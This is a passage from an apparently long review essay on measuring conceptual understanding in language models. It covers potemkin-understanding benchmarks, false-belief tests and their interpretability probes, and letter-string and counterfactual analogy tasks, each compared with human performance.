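Mancoridis and colleagues write that no human would give the combination of answers in the rhyme example. They support the wider claim with failures they chose because people who understand the concept typically wouldn't make them. They didn't test people on the tasks, so nobody knows how often someone who correctly defines one of these 32 concepts would fail to use it.

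People sometimes show a gap between defining a concept and using it. The LessWrong post points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams, and some mathematics students state a definition correctly and then argue from their own mental picture of the concept. In *The effects of testing the relationships among relational concepts*, people who took quizzes on definitions did better than a control group on later questions about definitions, including questions about new scenarios, but no better on questions about how the concepts relate to each other. Learning definitions gave them usable but incomplete knowledge of the concepts.

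So a definition is often not a true keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it hasn't necessarily misunderstood it in a non-human way. The gap between defining a concept and using it may still be much larger in models than in people. The LessWrong post, which is otherwise critical of the paper, includes a guess that people would fail less often than 20% to 30% of the time.

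An earlier study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), did collect human scores for a related pair of tasks, writing an answer and choosing the right one from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. In a summarising task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong options were far off topic but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate.

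These models are now old, and the human comparison is weak because the written answers came from existing datasets and the choices from crowdworkers. The study can therefore show that writing and choosing go together across tasks for people in general, but not that they do within one person, which is what a teacher relies on.

### What else the tasks demand

Under the formal definition, a single miscounted syllable makes f differ from f*, so a person who makes one slip would count as having misunderstood haiku unless slips are separated from misunderstandings, as in the distinction between performance and competence. Many of the benchmark tasks carry auxiliary demands, which leave plenty of room for slips.

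Generation tasks add the most demands beyond understanding the concept. A prompt for a literary technique combined a theme, a rule of form and a required word, so a model might have to write a paradox about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. For this concept, the model had to fill a three-by-three payoff table with distinct numbers so that exactly a given number of outcomes were Pareto optimal. Someone who understands Pareto optimality well might need several attempts on paper.

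On average, the seven models got about 71% of the game theory examples wrong, compared with 40% for literary techniques and 16% for biases. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL got every game theory example wrong. Game theory seems to be harder because the models have to build tables of numbers to a specification. Extra conditions alone don't explain the pattern, since the models also had to illustrate two biases while avoiding a third and usually managed it. The same difficulty with tables probably affects the overall editing results, because about 80% of the edits concerned game theory.

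Classification has fewer such demands, so its errors are harder to excuse, but its answer keys are more reliable in some subjects than in others. Deciding whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" takes judgment, and the models disagreed with the psychologists' majority on 31% to 41% of these questions. In game theory, where a mathematical definition settles the answer, they were wrong on 9% to 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, had the 9% error rate. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, was wrong on 23.5%.

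A model might make a classification error because it hasn't recalled the definition. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) tested something close to this by giving models definitions of the labels they had to apply. The definitions made the models' explanations much better but often didn't make their classifications more accurate, though they did help in specialised domains. This supports Mancoridis and colleagues, because it suggests that a model can be given the right definition and still not apply it.

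How much the excuses matter also depends on whether understanding consists of what a system can do or what it has inside, as in the dispute over Block's table. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which these two standards favor different systems. A table of observed distances for falling objects predicts 83% of test cases correctly, while a system that uses Newton's formula but ignores air resistance predicts only 76%, although the formula may reflect a deeper understanding. Similarly, a model that can't build the payoff table lacks an ability that full command of Pareto optimality requires, but the failure is only weak evidence that it represents the concept wrongly.

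### Models that contradict themselves

A model could have one mistaken but consistent idea of a concept, or several conflicting ideas. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write true and false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own example and asked whether the example was a true instance of the concept. They again doubled the share of disagreements, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means chance-level consistency.

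GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning its answers contradicted each other on 32% of the examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. The reasoning models did far better, with o1-mini at 0.16, DeepSeek-R1 at 0.04 and o3-mini at 0.03. The average was 0.22.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding. Incoherence fits GPT-4o's results, but it can't be the main explanation for DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself on about 2% of examples and still failed 39% of the generation tasks. Claude 3.5 was among the least consistent models but had the lowest failure rate in generation. The consistency test asked for examples without the elaborate conditions of the main benchmark, so those conditions may have caused many of DeepSeek-R1's failures. A consistent model isn't necessarily right, though, since it could make the same mistake twice.

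The researchers also devised an automatic test. When a model answered an MMLU question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, write a subtly wrong version of each answer, and then grade the answers. Claude, for example, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong. The average rate was 0.62, so about 31% of the grades differed from what was expected.

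Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a model may also fail to notice its own wrong answers. But that holds only if every unexpected grade comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model might instead make an arithmetic mistake, or fail to insert an error when asked to. More steps mean more chances to go wrong, which might be why o3-mini got 33% of the grades wrong in this test but contradicted itself on under 2% of examples in the simpler one.

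*Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) used a similar test and also found a gap. Models explained a topic, wrote questions based on the explanation, and then answered those questions less well than their explanations would suggest. Their accuracy correlated moderately with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so the test partly measures what ordinary benchmarks already measure.

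### Evidence from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on the leading reasoning models of 2026, so its failure rates describe models well behind current ones. Several newer studies use other methods to compare how well models explain a concept with how well they apply it.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on Hotelling markets, in which competing sellers choose where to set up. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy about 30% of the time but carried it out only once in 135 attempts. The newer GPT-5-mini carried it out in 7% to 26% of cases, depending on the condition. In one condition it described and carried out the correct strategy equally often, and the paper concludes that the gap between the two had closed. However, the paper's table lists a gap of 14.8% for that condition, apparently because some correct descriptions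 were paired with wrong actions. Both models described the strategy correctly less than half the time, so these failures are less striking than those of a model that defines nearly everything correctly.

Models can also have trouble with definitions themselves. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models rejected some correct definitions and had trouble noticing when something was missing, although the paper had expected them to be very good at identifying correct definitions. They did recognise terms used in the wrong context, and the paper concludes that they know the terminology well but have only a superficial grasp of how the concepts relate.

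*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, 2026) found that models gave ratings similar to people's when asked directly how much abstract concepts such as justice involve, for example, social life. When the models produced words freely, they relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states less. No model's responses correlated with people's at more than 0.37, while people's responses correlated with each other's at above 0.9. This shows a difference between answering a direct question and using the same information unprompted. However, the study judges models by their resemblance to people, and an association with justice can be unusual without being wrong.

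*InvestPhilBench* (2026), which tests whether models can apply the procedures of famous investors, reports that both weaker and frontier models describe these procedures better than they apply them. It attributes this gap to training on text, which describes procedures without giving practice in them, and proposes rewarding models for each correct step. If this explanation is right, the gap should narrow as developers train models by having them solve problems, though perhaps only for the kinds of problem they practise. DeepSeek-R1's low error rate in classifying game theory examples fits this explanation, but it was worse than DeepSeek-V3 at editing in all three domains, which does not fit.

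## False-belief tests

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The children had to point to where Maxi would look for it when he came home. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the children aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57% of those aged four to six did, and 86% of those aged six to nine.

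Psychologists call this a false-belief test and use it to study theory of mind. If Maxi had watched his mother move the chocolate, a child could answer correctly by pointing to where it is. In the false-belief version that answer is wrong, so the child has to keep Maxi's belief apart from the facts. In an abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, Wimmer and Perner argued that keeping them apart means representing the belief as wrong relative to what the child knows.

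Other evidence supports interpreting a child's pass this way. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite research showing that children get similar scores when retested, and that the scores correlate with social abilities such as detecting lies and avoiding faux pas. A failure is harder to interpret, because some psychologists think children under two can pass when the test doesn't depend on complex language, while others think only a verbal test can show real understanding of false beliefs.

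de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, cite a further condition for any such test, that no process simpler than theory of mind should be enough to pass it. Maxi's story probably meets this condition for a four-year-old, who has heard few stories like it. A language model has probably read many versions, some of them in psychology textbooks that explain the answer. It could pass by learning that characters in such stories look where they left things.

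### The first results with language models

Researchers first tested models on new stories. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't recall the answers. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do. The tasks included true-belief controls, in which the character's belief is correct, to catch a model that always names the old location. But the stories still followed a familiar plot, so the result didn't show whether GPT-4 could solve tasks with a different plot.

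Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a wider set of theory-of-mind tests from earlier research. It matched people on false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony and other non-literal language. Critics objected that many of these tests were probably in GPT-4's training data. *ToMBench* (2024) used items written from scratch, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on all its tasks. The gap fits the critics' explanation but doesn't prove it, since the new items may have been harder.

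In 2023, Tomer Ullman altered well-known false-belief items so that the usual answer was wrong. In one original item, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. In Ullman's version, the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original items but failed to recognise that the character's belief was different in the altered ones.

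Ullman concluded that these models probably did not have theory of mind. His results do show that passing the original items was poor evidence that a model could generally work out what a character knows. They don't show which step went wrong. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many of the errors came from not realising that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. When the researchers stated such facts explicitly, many of the errors disappeared.

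That makes knowledge of transparent objects look like an auxiliary demand, because someone could lack it and still reason well about beliefs. However, telling a model that the character can see the popcorn also gives away most of the answer. The corrected errors show that GPT-3.5-era models could often infer what a character believes from what she sees, but not that they could work out what she sees, which people have to do in ordinary life.

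### Balanced passages and open models

Two studies from 2026 address some of these problems by testing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 192 balanced passages. In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers measure the probabilities the model assigns to the next word.

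The set has 12 stories with 16 versions each. In each version, the character either sees the object being moved or doesn't, and the last sentence either contains "thinks" or describes an action, such as looking for the wine. The versions also vary which location comes first in the passage and which comes last, so a model that always names the last location mentioned would get half the answers right.

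Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran 41 models on these passages and calculated

log odds = log p(old location) − log p(new location)

A positive value means the model favours the old location. In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. Trott and colleagues call these models sensitive to what the character knows.

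A sensitive model can still give many wrong answers. In an invented example, a model assigns "fridge" three times the probability of "garage" when David was away, and 30 times when he watched. Its probabilities depend on what David knows, but it answers "fridge" both times, which is wrong when he was away. The best model in the study was right on 74.5% of the passages and the average was 56.4%, while 613 people, who read one passage each, were right 82.7% of the time. In a supplementary test, seven larger models were all sensitive, but their accuracy was only 57.8% to 73.4%.

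Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' word predictions could explain people's answers. They used each model's log odds to predict how people would respond, then added whether the character had seen the move. If a model tracked beliefs as well as people do, adding this information would have barely improved the predictions. It improved them considerably for all 41 models, which suggests that the statistics of language, at least as these models learn them, don't fully account for how people handle false beliefs.

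Patterns in word use do seem to account for a smaller effect. Both people and models named the old location more often after "thinks" than after an action verb, and the human effect was near the middle of the models' range. This is probably because people tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they are unsure that Bo went, and "knows" when they are sure. A reader can therefore learn to expect that what somebody "thinks" is untrue. In a false-belief test, that expectation leads to the right answer even if the reader ignores what the character saw.

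Kouwenhoven and colleagues examined this habit in 17 models, using the same passages. They first looked for leaked test items in the training data of the three model families that make it public, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and K2-V2, skipping sources that were very unlikely to contain the items, such as computer code and mathematical proofs. An index of crawled web pages listed seven copies of pages from the archives that hold the dataset, but none included the passages. The researchers concluded that the exact items were not in the OLMo models' training data. That rules out recall of the answers but not familiarity with the plot, since the passages closely resemble the classic test.

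Across the 17 models, larger ones did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. The table shows how often four sizes of the base model OLMo 2 answered correctly at the end of their main training. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how much more often the model named the old location when the character had missed the move than when the character had seen it.

| Parameters | Ending | False belief correct | True belief correct | Effect of what the character saw |
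|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | action | 25% | 77% | 2 points |
| 1 billion | "thinks" | 29% | 75% | 4 points |
| 7 billion | action | 4% | 100% | 4 points |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 69% | 25 points |
| 13 billion | action | 54% | 90% | 44 points |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 19% | 13 points |
| 32 billion | action | 83% | 75% | 58 points |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 35% | 33 points |

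The 13-billion-parameter model named the old location 81% of the time even when the character had watched the move. Most of its success on false-belief items came from favouring that location whatever the character saw, so it would look excellent on a test that contained only false beliefs and the word "thinks".

Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model should be credited with theory of mind only if it does equally well on true and false beliefs. That standard is useful for exposing a misleading habit, but it is too strict for deciding whether a model tracks knowledge at all, because adults also find the true-belief passages somewhat harder and are clearly sensitive to what the characters know. On passages ending with an action, the effect of what the character saw grew from 2 points in the smallest OLMo 2 model to 58 in the largest. The human accuracy of 82.7% implies an effect of about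 65 points. The larger models seem to have learned both the misleading habit and how to track knowledge.

### Changing a model from the inside

The link between "thinks" and the old location could be a coincidence of wording, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried to produce the effect inside a model. They used a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters that developers had trained to follow instructions. As a network processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The intervention worked as follows:

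1. The researchers took two passages that differed only in their ending, such as "Ed thinks the keys are in the" and "Ed goes to get the keys from the".
2. They ran the model on both and recorded the activations for the last token at a middle layer.
3. They subtracted the activations for the action ending from those for the "thinks" ending. The rest of the passage was the same, so the difference should mostly reflect the change of wording.
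4. They combined the differences from 11 of the 12 stories into a single list of numbers, which they call a "think vector".
5. They ran the model on the twelfth story and added the vector to its activations, or subtracted it, before the model finished computing its answer.

The vector was built without the test story, so it couldn't carry information about that story's locations. On false-belief passages ending with an action, adding the vector raised accuracy and subtracting it lowered accuracy. On true-belief passages with the same ending, the effects reversed. Subtracting the vector also raised accuracy on true-belief passages that contained "thinks".

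An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation between wording and scores, because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and the answers changed with it. Borsboom's account of validity calls for this kind of evidence, but here the intervention identifies a cause that the test isn't meant to measure. If the vector represented what Ed knows, adding it should not have pushed the model towards the old location even when Ed had seen the keys move. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, because it probably wouldn't have improved any of the scores.

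The experiment doesn't prove that the habit alone causes the answers, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that genuine reasoning about beliefs may also be present. They steered only one fairly small model, so the vector may have less influence in others.

### Where a model separates belief from fact

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked inside models for something closer to the capacity itself. They used short texts, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the cup's actual colour. The order of the two statements varied at random, and both colours always appeared, so a model couldn't succeed by copying the latest colour or the only one.

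Their method also changes activations, but it does so by copying part of them from one text to another. Suppose a model answers "blue" to a question about Anna in one text and "red" in a second text, where her belief is different. A search procedure finds a small part of the activations that changes the first answer from "blue" to "red" when it is copied from the second text into the first. The researchers then test whether copying the same part also affects the model's answers to other questions.

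The part that controlled answers about Anna's belief also controlled answers about the real colour, almost as strongly. So it seems to store a colour without marking it as somebody's belief or as a fact. Steele and colleagues call this part the value slot.

The researchers found the distinction between belief and fact at the end of the question, in what they call a router. To test this, they copied a small part of the activations from a text about another object with a third colour. In every case, in models from three families, the answer switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be. If the copied part had carried a colour, the model would have answered with the third one. Copying the corresponding part for reality had the opposite effect.

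A search for interventions that change a model's answers can find a part of the network that plays no role when the model runs normally. Steele and colleagues checked for this by removing the router from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, correct answers about beliefs fell from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to depend on the router.

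These results make it hard to argue that the models only retrieve stored answers. The models choose between a belief and a fact with a reusable component. In one model, this component, a router, was found using the word "believes" and also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced". In another part of the study, two characters painted an object different colours, and an observer saw only one of them paint. Changing which painter the observer saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about the observer's belief in 99% of cases.

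*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar evidence from a study of two other models with about 7 billion parameters. Simple classifiers could read both the character's belief and the true state of the world from the models' activations. Pushing the activations in the directions the classifiers had found also changed the models' answers, including on kinds of task the classifiers had not been trained on.

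A model can have a component that separates beliefs from facts and still use it unreliably. After a few worked examples, the 7-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 answered 90% of the belief questions correctly in Steele and colleagues' short texts. A nearly identical version got 4% right on Kouwenhoven and colleagues' false-belief passages that ended with an action. Those passages are longer, and the model has to infer the belief and then predict what the character will do. Steele and colleagues tested the internal mechanism only in models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, on a few sentence patterns that ask for a colour or a material. They take no position on whether what they found is a belief in the philosophical sense.

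### The same problem in a different setting

Someone who can reason about other minds should be able to do so in unfamiliar situations. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving GPT-4o the same problem in two settings. In the first, Jason has a closed box beside him and a covered basket about 50 steps away. He has beliefs about whether each contains apples, oranges or both, and he may dislike one of the fruits. The model predicts which container he will open. In the second setting, he is at a film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each film is action, romance or a mixture, and he may dislike one of the genres.

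Every fruit problem has an exact counterpart at the festival. The earlier film replaces the box, and waiting for the later film replaces walking to the basket. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents in each setting. They compared the predictions with those of a simple model of human reasoning, in which Jason makes the extra effort only if he believes the easy option offers nothing he likes. They also compared the predictions with those of cruder models that ignore beliefs, desires or effort.

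GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with the full human model in both settings, though less closely at the festival. But its predictions about fruit correlated at only 0.48 with its predictions about films. When it inferred Jason's beliefs and desires from his choice, its inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78 between the settings, while those about desires correlated at just 0.18. Even within one setting, it sometimes inferred beliefs and desires that, by its own predictions, would have led Jason to make a different choice.

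Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's social skill doesn't come from a single consistent theory of how minds work. The mismatch between its inferences and its predictions is good evidence for this, because it doesn't depend on any comparison with people. The low correlation between settings is weaker evidence. Walking 50 steps and waiting 85 minutes longer for a film are not obviously equal burdens, so a sensible person might also treat the two problems somewhat differently. Muchovej and colleagues based their expectation of correlations close to 1 on theory, not on people's scores in both settings. They tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which didn't write out its reasoning before answering, so the results may not hold for current models.

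### Reasoning models and altered items

Reasoning models do much better on altered items than GPT-3.5 did. De Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new items based on Ullman's alterations, so that models couldn't have seen them in training. They scored each item out of one point, giving full marks only when both the answer and the explanation were correct. On the ten items that didn't involve transparent containers or objects in plain view, Claude scored 10 when it could reason before answering and 7 when it couldn't. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5.

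In one of these items, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. With its reasoning mode off, Claude answered that Jake now believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues take errors like this to mean that the model already had the ability but didn't use it reliably, and that reasoning training mainly improves reliability. This is plausible, though Claude with its reasoning mode off isn't the same as a model that never had reasoning training.

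No model solved the other four items, although GPT-5 got half marks on two of them. Two of the four used transparent containers, and the other two placed an object on top of something, in plain view, rather than inside it. In one of these, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It apparently did not account for the flower being visible on the suitcase, which makes the usual answer wrong.

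De Haan and colleagues suggest that people solve these items easily because they picture the scene, which a model has to work out from the words. If so, the models' failures are partly failures of spatial reasoning. But no one can say how large the gap between people and models is without human scores on these items, particularly since Adu might reasonably glance at the chest first.

The preference for false beliefs also appears in reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results for *ParaphrasedToMi*, a benchmark of reworded stories about moved objects. The table gives some of these results and the effect of what the character saw, calculated as before on the assumption that every answer named either the old or the new location. The "effort" setting controls how much reasoning the model does.

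| Model | False belief correct | True belief correct | Effect of what the character saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 36.5 points |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37% | 35.5 points |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 46 points |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 28 points |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 29 points |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 points |

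With more reasoning, o3-mini named the object's old location more often. This raised its false-belief score from 62.5% to 99.5% but lowered its true-belief score by the same amount, so it became no better at telling the two situations apart. OpenAI's larger model o1 did become more sensitive to what the character saw as it reasoned more.

### Predicting others and adapting to them

In all these tests, a model must predict what somebody will think or do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this ability literal theory of mind and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to another agent's behaviour. When a person correctly predicts what a colleague will do, we assume the person can also act on the prediction, because people usually reason consistently from one question to the next. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for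 language models. They found that many open models predicted a partner's behaviour well but had trouble adapting to it, even when the partner followed a very simple strategy.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested adaptation directly by having models and people play repeated games against computer opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponents differed in how deeply they reasoned about the player's next move. GPT-5 outscored people against every kind of opponent, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

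In the other game, the player is an employee who works or shirks, and an employer decides whether to inspect, adapting to the employee's choices. GPT-5's earnings didn't differ significantly from people's. GPT-4.1 also matched people when it had to predict the employer's move before choosing, but earned much less otherwise. Gemini 2.0 Flash likewise earned more when it made predictions first, although those predictions were less accurate than chance. Higher earnings therefore didn't always come from better predictions, which supports Riemer and colleagues' distinction.

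GPT-5's results show that a model can adapt to an opponent at least as well as people do, but they don't quite show that it is better at reasoning about minds. In rock-paper-scissors, people had at most three seconds for each choice, while the models' prompts included a record of the earlier rounds. People might play better with a written record and plenty of time. A player could also do well by spotting patterns in the moves without thinking of the opponent as having beliefs.

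*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) comes closer to testing the use of beliefs, because models have to plan actions that will make a character believe something. All the models were better at goals that involved only the state of the world than at goals that involved beliefs. Older models were worse at influencing what one character believes about another's beliefs than at influencing a simple belief, but newer models did both about equally well.

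### What current models' scores support

The latest broad comparison with people is less favourable to models. In *CogBattery* (2026), people answered 98.3% of false-belief questions and 98.8% of true-belief questions correctly, while the models averaged 77.2% and 89.2%. But only nine of the 54 models had 27 billion parameters or more, and the average weights small and large models equally, so it is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5, the most advanced model in the studies of games and altered items, dates from August 2025 and is also well behind the strongest models.

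The evidence still shows that language models do not pass false-belief tests only by repeating stories they have read. Even fairly small models have internal components that distinguish a character's belief from the facts, and reasoning models solve most new items written so that the familiar answer is wrong. Current leading models can probably keep track of who knows what in a short, clearly written story, and they are unlikely to do worse at this than GPT-5.

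A high false-belief score doesn't support the claim that a model has theory of mind across the situations in which people use it. A model can score high largely because it tends to answer with the object's original location, so the score means little without a true-belief score on matching stories. The score also doesn't show that the model can work out what people can see in an unusual scene, or act well on what it has inferred. Supporting those claims requires altered items that people have also taken, and tasks in which the model interacts with someone over many turns. Failing a single altered story is weak evidence that a model lacks theory of mind unless separate questions show that it understood what each character could see.

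## Letter-string analogies

Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies in the 1980s to study how people carry a pattern from one situation to another. Solving them takes little knowledge beyond the order of the alphabet. For example, if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter of abcd moved one place along the alphabet, and the same change turns l into m. The rule "replace the last letter with e" would give ijke instead, so the problem has no single correct answer, although people mostly agree on the best one.

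In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter strings and three other kinds of analogy problem to OpenAI's GPT-3. The letter strings involved six changes: adding the next letter to a sequence, replacing the last letter with the one after it, replacing the first letter with the one before it, removing a repeated letter, correcting a misplaced letter, and sorting. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of problem. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, quote the paper's conclusion that GPT-3 has "a very general capacity to identify and generalize" patterns without training on the task. They object that such problems may have been in GPT-3's training data, a possibility that Webb, Holyoak and Lu had acknowledged.

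### A familiar task under a new convention

One way to test this objection is to change a convention that most text follows while keeping the reasoning that the task requires. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) calls the result a counterfactual task. It describes a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conventions, such as the number base used in arithmetic. A model that has learned addition in general should do about as well in a new base, while a model that has mostly learned the answers to base-10 sums should do worse.

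In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column carries at nine. Wu and colleagues give the example of 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, which gives another 0 and a leading 1. GPT-4 answered every two-digit sum correctly in base 10 but 23.4% in base 9, or 38.6% when the researchers told it to think step by step.

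To test whether GPT-4 failed because it ignored the instruction to use base 9, Wu and colleagues used a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer depends on the new convention. They asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right, so it had mostly understood the convention but still couldn't reliably add with it.

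GPT-4 also scored higher in bases common in computing (82.3% in base 8 and 63% in base 16) than in base 11 (38.4%). This suggests that familiarity mattered as well as difficulty. But after 16 worked examples, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained, but the improvement seems just as important, because there are thousands of two-digit sums in base 9 and 16 examples can't supply all the answers. GPT-4 probably had a fairly general method of addition that it used unreliably. Wu and colleagues accept that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They had no human scores for base 9 and only suggested that people would cope given enough time.

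### Shuffled and invented alphabets

Hodel and West applied the same idea to letter strings. They told GPT-3 to use a fictional alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n, and increased the step between letters from one place to two. In this alphabet, if xylk becomes xylb, then tnjr becomes tnja. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem. On the other two, removing repeated letters and sorting, it did about as well as before. Those two don't require a letter from outside the given string. The 121 undergraduates who took the altered problems still scored well.

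GPT-3 also struggled with the ordinary alphabet when the task used the larger step. An earlier version of the paper, *Response* (2023), reports accuracy of about 30% at extending sequences and below 20% at changing the first letter. Hodel and West were lenient in judging whether GPT-3 had understood the shuffled alphabet, accepting scores as low as 30% of its original level.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic test with 263 participants. They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others entirely out of symbols. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level regardless of how many letters had moved. The accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped on the altered alphabets, most of all on the symbol alphabets. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75%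 of these problems right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%.

The symbol problems only involved replacing a symbol with the next or previous one, so leaving out easier types, such as removing a repeated letter, may explain part of the steeper drop. People's advantage also shrank as the problems became more complicated. When the second string had one added complication, such as reversed order or doubled letters, people's accuracy fell to 36% and GPT-4's to 27%. With three complications, accuracy was 26% for people and about 20% for GPT-4.

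Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension more strictly than Hodel and West did, giving each model an alphabet and asking which letter came after or before another. Even when the letters involved had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97% of the time. GPT-3 was right 82% of the time for the next letter, and GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time for the previous one, so misunderstanding the alphabet is a more plausible explanation for these two models' errors on the analogies than for GPT-4's.

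### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argue that the altered problems carry an auxiliary demand, because solving them requires a model to convert letters into positions in the shuffled alphabet, and language models count badly. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, using distances from −2 to 2, it was right only 10.8% of the time, less often than if it had picked one of those five numbers at random.

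The researchers then gave GPT-4 a tool that let it write and run computer code. Its accuracy rose from 21.7% to roughly the level of the human participants (99 people for one-place steps and 97 for two-place steps). When the researchers told the same system not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code also helped, but its accuracy remained well below the human level.

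The problems were public before OpenAI finished collecting GPT-4's training data. The 2024 preprint of the reply describes a test, intended to rule out contamination, that used a new shuffled alphabet. The system with code did almost as well on it as on the original problems. An older version of GPT-4, whose training data predated the problems, did about as badly without code as the newer one.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 had done worse because it lacked something the code supplied. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, this excuses the failure only if the missing thing is separate from analogical reasoning, and whether it is separate is harder to determine.

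### What the code supplied

The preprint reproduces GPT-4's work on one problem, in which qahv becomes qahm and the solver must change kwbf in the same way:

1. GPT-4 wrote code to look up the letters' positions in the shuffled alphabet. Counting from zero, qahv became 12, 13, 14, 15 and qahm became 12, 13, 14, 17.
2. It noted in words that only the last position had changed, from 15 to 17.
3. It wrote more code to find the position of f, add two, look up the letter there and put together the answer, kwbt.

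Webb and colleagues write that GPT-4 relied on code only to convert letters into positions, but in this example the code also applied the rule. GPT-4 still had to decide what to look up and work out the rule without instructions from the prompt or the code tool. However, the rule was much easier to see once the letters had become numbers, because text contains many number sequences and very little about this alphabet.

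Lewis and Mitchell object that converting letters to numbers goes against the purpose of letter-string problems, which Hofstadter and Mitchell designed so that arithmetic would play no role. They also deny that the problems require counting, such as working out that p is the 21st letter of the new alphabet. If bfzt becomes bfzn, a solver only has to see that n comes right after t in that alphabet, then replace the c in pdic with the letter right after it to get pdis.

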